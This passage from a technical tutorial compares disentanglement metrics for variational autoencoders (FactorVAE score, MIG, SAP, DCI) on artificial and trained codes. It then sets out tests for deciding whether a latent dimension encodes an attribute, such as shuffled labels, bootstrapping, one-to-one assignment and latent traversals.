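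In another test, each dimension gradually took on some of the next attribute, until it contained equal parts of both. Most measures based on information or prediction fell steadily as the mixing increased, but the FactorVAE score stayed high, and the older β-VAE metric stayed perfect even when the parts were equal. By the variance formula, the FactorVAE score should stay at 1 up to weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then drop to about 0.5 at equal weights, where two dimensions tie for every attribute. Some gap-based measures instead reach 0 as soon as a dimension encodes two attributes equally, so they cannot distinguish this code from one in which every dimension encodes all eight. DCI can distinguish them, since its formula gives 0.67 when each dimension encodes two of the eight attributes equally.

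Copies of an attribute separate the measures most clearly. Carbonneau and colleagues stored angles in three ways, each time with eight dimensions in total:

| Storage of each angle | FactorVAE score | Vary-one score | MIG | SAP | DCI completeness, lasso | DCI completeness, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Two copies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
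| Four copies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The FactorVAE score does not penalise copies of a latent dimension, and MIG penalises two copies as heavily as four. Only DCI with a random forest reflects the number of copies. DCI with lasso gives a perfect 1.0 because the regression keeps only one copy.

SAP's value of 0.6 for cosine and sine depends on an arbitrary choice of where to start measuring the angle. Between 0° and 360°, an angle correlates linearly with its sine (R² is about 0.61) but not with its cosine. Measuring from a starting point 45° away would make the two equally good predictors and reduce SAP to 0 without changing the code.

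Almost every measure handles nonlinear codes poorly. Linear regression underrates them, and equal-width binning puts too many of their values in the same bin. One of Zhang and Sugiyama's codes stores the square of each attribute and gets a MIG of 0.88 instead of 1 because of binning. With 20 equal-width bins, the squares 0, 0.01 and 0.04 fall into the same bin, and merging three of 11 equally common values loses 12% of the information. DCI with a random forest avoids both problems.

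Carbonneau and colleagues also tested what happens when the list of attributes is incomplete. They kept a perfect code for eight attributes and computed the measures with only some of those attributes listed. The FactorVAE score stayed perfect, while the vary-one score fell because fixing all but one of the listed attributes leaves the unlisted ones free to vary, and any of their dimensions can have the highest variance. However, this test covers only codes that capture every listed attribute. If a code misses one, dimensions for unlisted attributes raise the FactorVAE score, as the lighting example showed.

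Their summary lists the FactorVAE score as measuring none of modularity, compactness and explicitness, and recommends DCI with a random forest as the best all-round metric. One of their objections to the FactorVAE score and similar metrics is that they produce no matrix of dimensions and attributes to help with debugging. The published score is only a number, but the vote table is such a matrix, and so is a table of average variance declines. DCI, however, is slow and needs careful tuning. On Cars3D, Zhang and Sugiyama measured running times of 897 seconds for DCI and 3.8 seconds for the FactorVAE score.

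### Agreement on trained models

The measures often disagree on trained models, and there one cannot tell which is right, as one can on artificial codes. Kim and Mnih found a correlation of 0.40 between two measures, which is modest for measures so similar: both are based on the reduction in variation when one attribute is fixed.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and found systematic differences between measures. They attribute these to differences in how the measures define disentanglement and how they estimate the relation between dimensions and attributes. An earlier version of the study compared six measures. Carbonneau and colleagues report that five of them agreed well on dSprites but only mildly on more realistic data.

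Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of penalty strength and code size on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, then ranked the 36 models by each measure. Many pairs of rankings agreed only weakly and some were inversely related, so the choice of measure would often have changed which model ranked first.

Zhang and Sugiyama report that the FactorVAE score has an average rank correlation of −0.17 with DCI disentanglement and also with MIG. This is weak evidence of disagreement because each average covers only four models on each of four datasets. If there were no ties, each measure ordered 10 of the 24 pairs of models the same way as the FactorVAE score and 14 the opposite way. The correlations also appear to rest on the index comparison and the unusual version of MIG, so they provide little evidence about the standard measures.

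### Fixing one attribute or varying one

The two variance-based scores would agree completely if every dimension were a sum of separate functions of independent attributes. Fixing an attribute would then remove its share of a dimension's variance, and varying only that attribute would leave the same share. The dimension with the lowest normalised variance when an attribute is fixed would therefore have the highest when only that attribute varies. For the same reason, the three mixed dimensions also get a perfect 1 on the vary-one score.

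A large gap between the scores suggests that attributes interact, so that the dimension that responds most to one attribute depends on the values of the others. Kim and colleagues found such gaps when they applied both scores to the same models. Their datasets included computer-generated faces with four attributes and the ovals from dSprites. The DCI values here are the ones they obtained with random forests:

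| Dataset and model | FactorVAE score (%) | Vary-one score (%) | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, VAE | 100.0 | 93.4 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Faces, FactorVAE | 100.0 | 92.8 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Ovals, VAE | 97.2 | 53.2 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Ovals, β-VAE | 75.3 | 70.2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Ovals, FactorVAE | 100.0 | 80.6 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Ovals, RF-VAE | 100.0 | 95.4 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

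Kim and colleagues suggest that redundancy inflates the FactorVAE score, because a code can score highly while storing an attribute in several dimensions. This fits the results on the faces, where the VAE used eight dimensions for four attributes and FactorVAE used seven. Both had high disentanglement and lower completeness, which indicates that each dimension mostly captured one attribute, but some attributes were spread over several dimensions.

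The VAE's disentanglement on ovals is 0.32, so its dimensions probably mix attributes, and do so differently in different parts of the data. Copies of an attribute across dimensions do not explain the result. Carbonneau and colleagues found that copies alone leave the vary-one score at 1.0, and RF-VAE, Kim and colleagues' own model, still scored 95.4% with rotation spread over two dimensions. Differences in scale may also account for part of the gap, since the published description of the two scores has no normalisation step.

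The ranking also depends on the choice of score. On ovals, the VAE is 22 points ahead of the β-VAE on the FactorVAE score but 17 points behind it on the vary-one score. DCI also ranks the β-VAE higher.

### What a disagreement suggests about the code

MIG is sensitive to both splitting and mixing, whereas DCI disentanglement responds mainly to mixing. Together with the FactorVAE score, they can narrow down the cause of a poor or suspicious result:

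| FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement | A code that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near 0 | High | Clean dimensions, with each attribute split or copied |
| High | Near 0 | Low | Dimensions that mix attributes, for example after a rotation |
| Near chance | High | Low | One dimension that holds several attributes, with the others almost empty |

A representation can have a high MIG and a chance-level FactorVAE score because MIG does not penalize a dimension for encoding several attributes. Suppose one dimension takes a different value for each of the four combinations of two yes-or-no attributes, and all other dimensions are constant. That dimension determines both attributes and the others carry no information about either, so MIG is 1, its maximum. The FactorVAE procedure selects the same dimension whichever attribute is held fixed, so the score is 0.5, no better than guessing.

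A rotated code can combine a high score with a very low MIG. If two normally distributed attributes are rotated by 40°, each explains 59% of the variance of one dimension and 41% of the other's, so the votes are always right. But the two dimensions carry 0.44 and 0.27 nats of information about each attribute, and the gap of 0.18 nats is about 8% of the 2.30 nats of entropy in an attribute with ten equally common values. In Saha and colleagues' comparison, AVAE showed a similar pattern on 3D Shapes, with a score of 72.9% and a MIG of 0.08. A split code could produce the same values, but the rise in MIG along the estimated directions suggests a rotation.

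Cars3D is a less clear case. Zheng and colleagues retrained the FactorVAE model on it and obtained a score of 0.708 with a DCI of 0.135. The score is still 56% of the way from chance to perfect. A dimension whose importance is divided 60%, 25% and 15% among the three attributes would have about the same DCI. Taken at face value, these results mean that the dimensions mix attributes heavily, but the same dimension still usually varies least when a given attribute is fixed.

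However, the low DCI may be partly due to the predictor. One of the three attributes, car identity, has 183 values and is hard to predict from a short code. In Zhang and Sugiyama's experiments, DCI informativeness was 0.54 to 0.59 on Cars3D and 0.76 to 0.99 on 3D Shapes. An unpredictable attribute can lower the disentanglement score of dimensions that each encode only one attribute. Suppose two dimensions each copy a different one of three attributes, and the code contains nothing about the third. Tree-based software often scales the importances for every attribute to add up to 1. If the predictor for the third attribute relies equally on both dimensions, each dimension gets importances of 1, 0 and 0.5, and its disentanglement is 0.42 although it encodes only one attribute.

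The measures can also rank models differently. When Zheng and colleagues retrained existing methods on Cars3D, the original EncDiff had a FactorVAE score of 0.779 and a DCI of 0.250, while DisCo, a method based on generative adversarial networks, had a FactorVAE score of 0.727 and a DCI of 0.319. DisCo's FactorVAE score varied so much across its three seeds that the difference in that score could be chance, but the difference in DCI is larger than the variation between seeds.

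Replacing the FactorVAE score with two other measures may not show which model is better, because the two can disagree. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) trained *entropy-ordered flows*, invertible networks whose latent dimensions each change the image in a direction roughly perpendicular to the others. They compared on 3D Shapes with AnnealedVAE, a VAE variant that gradually relaxes the limit on how much information the code may hold. AnnealedVAE had the higher MIG (0.35 versus 0.15), but the flow had the higher DCI (0.52 versus 0.20). Both differences are much larger than the standard deviations across seeds, which were at most 0.03.

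AnnealedVAE's scores suggest that one dimension stands out for many of the attributes but that dimensions encode several attributes each. For the flow, the more likely explanation is that some attributes are split across dimensions. Three of the six attributes in 3D Shapes are hues, which are cyclic, and encoding each hue in two clean dimensions would lower MIG without affecting DCI disentanglement. Galperin and Köthe did not test this, but a table of how much each dimension's variance falls when each attribute is fixed would do so. If the explanation is right, fixing a hue would sharply reduce the variance of two dimensions that no other attribute affects.

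## Deciding whether to accept a match

Someone who wants to label a latent dimension "size" and rely on the label needs more than a score. The procedure below uses the same kind of batches as the FactorVAE score but keeps the variances:

1. Print the average variance decline for every pair of dimension and attribute.
2. Find the largest decline in the size column. Require a margin over the next dimension in that column and over the next attribute in that dimension's row.
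3. Measure accuracy for each attribute separately.
4. Compare the decline with the results for shuffled labels and for an untrained encoder, and resample the batches to see how much the margins vary.
5. Allow "no match" and "several dimensions" as answers.
6. Repeat the procedure on encoders trained from other random seeds.

### Reading the table in both directions

Here is an invented table of average variance declines for three independent attributes:

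| Dimension | Size | Colour | Angle | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Size |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.01 | Mixed |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.93 | Angle, with dimension 4 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 | Angle, with dimension 3 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | No match |

With large batches, this code would get a FactorVAE score of 1, and the majority vote would label dimension 2 "colour". When colour is fixed, the decline for dimension 2 is 0.34 larger than for any other dimension, but only 0.09 larger than its own decline when size is fixed. In a linear code, the square root of the ratio between a dimension's declines for two attributes gives the relative strength of its responses to them. One standard deviation of colour therefore moves dimension 2 only 1.1 times as far as one standard deviation of size. For dimension 1, size has 3.7 times the effect of colour.

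The margin to require depends on how the match will be used, and is best chosen before looking at the table. When attributes are independent, a decline above 0.5 is guaranteed to be the largest in its row, because the declines in a row cannot add up to more than 1. The same guarantee does not hold within a column, as dimensions 3 and 4 show.

A metric that uses only one of the margins can miss such cases. 3CharM, which Julka and colleagues also call DCIMIG, computes a gap between attributes for each dimension, then scores each attribute by the largest gap among the dimensions that capture it. An attribute that two dimensions each capture cleanly therefore scores as well as an attribute that only one dimension captures cleanly.

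### Accuracy for each attribute

The accuracy for size in the vote table measures how often the procedure correctly identifies size as the fixed attribute, but not how well the matched dimension predicts an object's size. Mahon and colleagues' single-neuron classification tests this by predicting size from that dimension alone. The score is (a − r)/(1 − r), where a is the prediction accuracy and r is the agreement expected by chance. With six equally common sizes, r is 1/6, so an accuracy of 0.50 gives a score of 0.40.

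On 3D Shapes, a β-VAE averaged 20% on this measure, while a network given the whole code was almost always right. Removing the matched dimension lowered that network's accuracy by only 8 percentage points. A label on the matched dimension would therefore have given little information about where the model stored the attribute.

These figures are still averages over attributes, so they can hide a failure on a single attribute. The β-VAE that Gupta and colleagues trained on hue and scale had about the same overall modularity as their own model, but its best dimension for hue removed 67% of the uncertainty about hue, compared with 89% for their model.

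### Shuffled labels, untrained encoders and resampling

Shuffling the size labels among the images breaks any link between size and the code, so any decline that remains in the size column is due to chance. The real match was chosen as the largest decline over all dimensions, so it should be compared with the largest decline from each shuffle. After 1,000 shuffles, one can accept the match only if the real decline exceeds 99% of these largest declines.

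The chance level can be large enough to matter. If n images have an attribute with m values, and each group's variance uses the number of images in the group as its divisor, the average decline after shuffling is (m − 1)/(n − 1). For 2,000 images of the 183 cars in Cars3D, this is 182/1,999, or 0.09, for a dimension unrelated to the car's identity. Dividing by one less than the group size removes this bias but not the random variation around it.

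An ordinary shuffle of the size labels also breaks the link between size and other attributes. If large objects are usually red, a dimension that encodes only colour will easily match the real size labels better than the shuffled ones. Shuffling the size labels only among objects of the same colour preserves the correlation, and this false match then does no better than chance.

Several untrained encoders with the same architecture provide a different baseline. The matched dimension's variance should decline clearly more than that of the best dimension in any of them. Otherwise, training may have contributed nothing to the match.

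Neither control tests whether the individual dimensions matter, as opposed to the code as a whole. Smith tested this by comparing a trained code with random mixtures of its own dimensions, which contain the same information. In one experiment, Smith trained a code on 3D Shapes images with randomly shifted hues. The code had a pair of dimensions for each of three hues. The pairs predicted their hues better than the random mixtures did in all six training runs when the typical size of the shifts differed between images, but in none when it was the same for every image.

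*Bootstrapping* the batches shows how precise the margins are. One draws batches with replacement, recomputes the table, and repeats this 1,000 times, keeping the number of batches for each attribute value the same. It is reasonable to accept the match only if both margins exceed the chosen minimum in at least 95% of the repetitions. If the batches share many images, one should resample the images instead, because treating the batches as independent makes the margins look too precise.

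### One-to-one assignment

The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total, which is the kind Mahon and colleagues recommend. In *Structural Equation–VAE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate SE-VAE, a model for tables of measurements such as survey answers. Their *permutation alignment* pairs latent dimensions with attributes by absolute correlation and averages the pairs' correlations.

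The same algorithm works with variance declines:

| Dimension | Size | Colour | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Taken separately, size and colour both match dimension 2 best. The best one-to-one assignment pairs size with dimension 1, colour with dimension 2 and angle with dimension 3, for a total of 1.70. Swapping the dimensions for size and colour would reduce the total to 1.30.

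With three attributes, one can check all six assignments by hand, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million. The algorithm avoids checking them all because adding a constant to a whole row or column changes the total of every complete assignment by the same amount. It first converts the values so that a smaller total is better, then adjusts the rows and columns until no entry is negative and it can choose one zero in each row and column. This assignment is optimal because its total is zero and no other total can be lower.

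An optimal assignment can still contain bad matches. If dimension 3 encoded unlabelled lighting and had a decline of 0.02 for angle, the algorithm would still pair it with angle, because the other two dimensions contribute more when matched to other attributes. The average can also hide bad matches. For example, eight correlations of 0.95 and two of 0.10 average 0.78.

The same problem arises in an example from Mahon and colleagues, where one dimension partly encodes both colour and shape and the other is pure noise. A one-to-one assignment must match the noise dimension to either colour or shape. This is reasonable in a metric, because the noise dimension predicts its attribute badly and lowers the score, but someone using the assignment to label the dimensions would give the noise a false label.

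One solution is to give each attribute a "no match" option with a value equal to the smallest acceptable decline. If that value is 0.20, the algorithm will leave angle unmatched rather than accept a decline of 0.02. It will still keep only one dimension of a sine and cosine pair, so identifying an attribute that is spread over several dimensions requires reading the table.

### Other training seeds

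Retraining the same model can put size in a different dimension or fail to separate it at all. Which dimension encodes size doesn't matter, so the comparison should be based on the number of runs in which at least one dimension passes the test for size.

Results can differ widely between runs. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained a β-VAE on dSprites with three seeds and obtained DCI disentanglement values from 0.157 to 0.471. A failure under another seed does not refute a label that was well tested on one encoder, but it means that the label has to be tested again after retraining and that the training method does not reliably produce such a dimension.

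### Changing a dimension and decoding the result

The tests so far change the image and observe the code. If the model has a decoder, one can also change one dimension of the code and observe the decoded image, as in a latent traversal. If the dimension controls size, the object should grow or shrink and otherwise stay the same.

A traversal from one image can mislead, because the same dimension may have a different effect on another image, as Gupta and colleagues found for hue. A narrow range may miss the effect, and a wide one may produce codes unlike any the decoder was trained on. Visual inspection can also miss small changes in other attributes, but when the attributes are known, one can measure the decoded images instead. On dSprites, the number of white pixels gives the size of a given shape, and their average position gives its location. Averaging the changes over many starting images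 produces another table of dimensions and attributes, which shows which attributes each dimension changes and which dimensions change each attribute.

In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) turn traversals into a variance test that needs no known attributes. For each input, they move one dimension through many values, usually 1,000, decode the results and compute the variance of each output feature. They then average these variances over the inputs. On a dataset of white wines, one dimension of their model, bfVAE, mainly changed fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, which suggests the label "acidity".

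For images, the features are pixels, so the test shows where the image changes but not which attribute caused the change. For example, enlarging an object and moving it both change the pixels along its edge. The variances also depend on the traversal range, and doubling a small range roughly quadruples them. Lang and colleagues found that ranges centred on each input's own code worked better than a fixed range for all inputs.

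Lang and colleagues must match dimensions across training runs before they can average the results. Within each run, they separate informative from uninformative dimensions, then use the run with the largest number of informative dimensions as a reference. They pair the dimensions whose variances across features have the highest correlation, remove that pair, and repeat until the remaining correlations fall below a threshold. They note that the Hungarian algorithm, applied to all dimensions, would force matches among the uninformative ones.

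In the step-by-step method, an early choice can block a better overall match. For example, dimension A might have correlations of 0.90 and 0.85 with two reference dimensions, while dimension B has 0.85 and 0.10 with the same two. If A is matched to the first reference dimension because 0.90 is the highest correlation, B is left with 0.10. Matching A to the second and B to the first gives 0.85 for both.

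Roy and colleagues used interventions to test six types of VAE on five datasets, with 90 training runs in total. They changed attributes of the input to see which latent dimensions responded, and moved each dimension from −3 to 3 to see how much the decoded image changed. Their *causal effect strength* is the average squared change in the image.

Effect strength measures how much a dimension matters to the decoder, not how cleanly it encodes an attribute. On 3D Shapes, the average effect strength was lower for a β-VAE than for an ordinary VAE (18.8 against 22.8), although the β-VAE had the higher DCI (0.81 against 0.67). Roy and colleagues acknowledge that moving a large object and slightly changing the colour of a wide area can have the same effect strength.

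### Why encoding and decoding tests can disagree

Suppose that size and colour are independent with variance 1, and that a code stores them as

z₁ = size
z₂ = size + colour

Suppose z₁ is size and z₂ is size plus colour, where the two attributes are independent and have equal variance. Fixing size removes all the variance of z₁ and half the variance of z₂, so z₁ passes every encoding test for size. But a perfect decoder has to recover colour as z₂ − z₁, so raising z₁ by 1 while holding z₂ fixed makes the object larger and also lowers its colour value by 1. Raising z₂ alone changes only colour, even though z₂ depends equally on both attributes in the encoding test.

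Both tests are correct, but they measure different things. Someone can read an object's size from z₁, but has to move z₁ and z₂ together to change the size without changing the colour.

A dimension can also correlate with an attribute without controlling it. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) changed one dimension, decoded the result into an image and encoded that image again to see which dimensions responded. In a β-VAE trained on 3D Shapes, DCI linked dimension 4 to scale. Changing dimension 20 moved dimension 4, but changing dimension 4 did not move dimension 20. They concluded that dimension 20 mainly controlled scale and that dimension 4 was only correlated with it.

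Their test can also reveal codes that no real image produces. If a change leads to such a code, the decoder tends to generate an image more like its training data, and encoding that image changes other dimensions as well. However, the test uses the encoder to measure the decoded image, so it cannot detect a change that doesn't affect the encoder's output.

In some models, a traversal can look ineffective. A VQ-VAE replaces each code vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so a small change to the vector often has no effect on the image. On dSprites, Roy and colleagues measured an average effect of 0.17 for the VQ-VAE and about 8 for an ordinary VAE, even though the VQ-VAE reconstructed images best. Swapping list entries would test a VQ-VAE more fairly than making small changes to the vector.

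Roy and colleagues also found that almost every unit had a single meaning when they measured units by their effects on the output. Their earlier study, which used activations, had found this for only 27–59% of units. They attribute the difference to correlations that activations pick up. But the new measure gave nearly perfect scores for every model and dataset, including models with a DCI of about 0.1, so it may be unable to detect units that mix several meanings.

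### From symptom to next test

When a match fails, the way it fails suggests what to test next:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie between two dimensions for one attribute | The code splits or copies the attribute, or is rotated | Predict the attribute from each dimension alone and from both; then look for a direction, as Saha and colleagues do |
| Near-tie between two attributes in one dimension | The dimension is mixed, or the attributes are correlated | Fix both attributes, or reweight the examples to remove the correlation |
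| Low accuracy for one attribute | The code lacks the attribute or spreads it over several dimensions, or the labels are noisy | Train a small network to predict it from the whole code, and check a sample of labels |
| Match lost under another seed | The attribute moved to another dimension, or training mixed it with others | Search all dimensions of the new code, then look for a direction |
| Decline no larger than with shuffled labels | The dimension does not encode the attribute, encodes it only in combination with others, or has too few examples per value | Add examples and compute the total-order index |
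| Large decline, but changing the dimension does not change the attribute | The dimension only follows the attribute, or the traversal uses unsuitable values | Use values from real images, then decode and encode again |
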